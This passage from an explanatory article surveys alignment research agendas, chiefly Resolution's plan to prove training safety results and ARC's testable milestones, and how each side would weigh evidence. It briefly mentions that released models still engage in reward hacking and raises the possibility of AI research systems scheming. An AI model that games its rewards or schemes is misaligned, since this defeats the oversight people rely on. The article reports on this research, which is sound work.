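Irving left the UK AI Security Institute to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its other founders come from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that approaches alignment through singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Coefficient Giving funds Resolution with a grant of up to $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

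Its founders argue that the companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before it exists. They want to prove that, under stated assumptions about training, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. They do not expect to prove this for neural networks, but they hope to move real training closer to the theorems' conditions, even if it never meets them exactly.

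Supporters of theory-first research also expect different fields to help solve one another's open problems. For example, a debate protocol may be safe when both sides play perfectly, but that doesn't help if training can't produce perfect play. Learning theory might show whether it can. Automation is supposed to let a small organisation pursue many such combinations at once. The launch announcement calls a proof "worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue.

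That figure is optimistic for work on simplified models, and the announcement says that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides. It also acknowledges other doubts. Language models make mistakes, and the hardest to catch are in work that depends on judgment, such as choosing a definition. A proof checker will reject a false proof but accept a correct theorem about a badly chosen definition. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is only two to three years away. Resolution may also recruit experienced people whom other alignment groups need, while offering few places to beginners.

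### What evidence each side would accept

Christiano has made ARC's plan easier to test. He thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months of his return in August 2026. ARC is prepared to give up any method that scales worse than training. He says that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of very small models, would be a huge milestone. One of them has 432 parameters and picks out the second-largest number in a list. ARC also says that it should eventually be able to predict how much less often a chess network wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out the games. If ARC can't explain purely computational systems like these, it will no longer be able to attribute its failure to the messiness of real data.

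Vaintrob also wants evidence in the form of new results about particular systems. Matolcsi's standard is harder to meet with an argument, because he expects any answer to his three questions to convince him for a while. ARC's approach lost to importance sampling in an early experiment, but he does not treat that result as conclusive.

Irving would count even a failure to find solutions as a kind of success. Resolution intends to publish obstacles as readily as solutions, and it stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could warn people if it finds only obstacles. He most wants a simplified setting in which one training method provably works and another provably fails, followed by experiments that show the same difference. He says that nobody can yet write down such a proof for the oversight methods that companies use.

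Evidence about the adversary is harder to agree on. Irving points out that companies have tried hard to stop reward hacking and that their released models still do it. People who expect Basinland can point to the experiments in which good behaviour spread. But none of this evidence comes from a broadly superhuman model, so either side can say that the other's won't carry over. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* proposes questions that bear on both views, such as which kinds of training produce lasting alignment and whether oversight can work beyond human ability, but notes that they may not yet be precise enough for any one answer to settle the matter.
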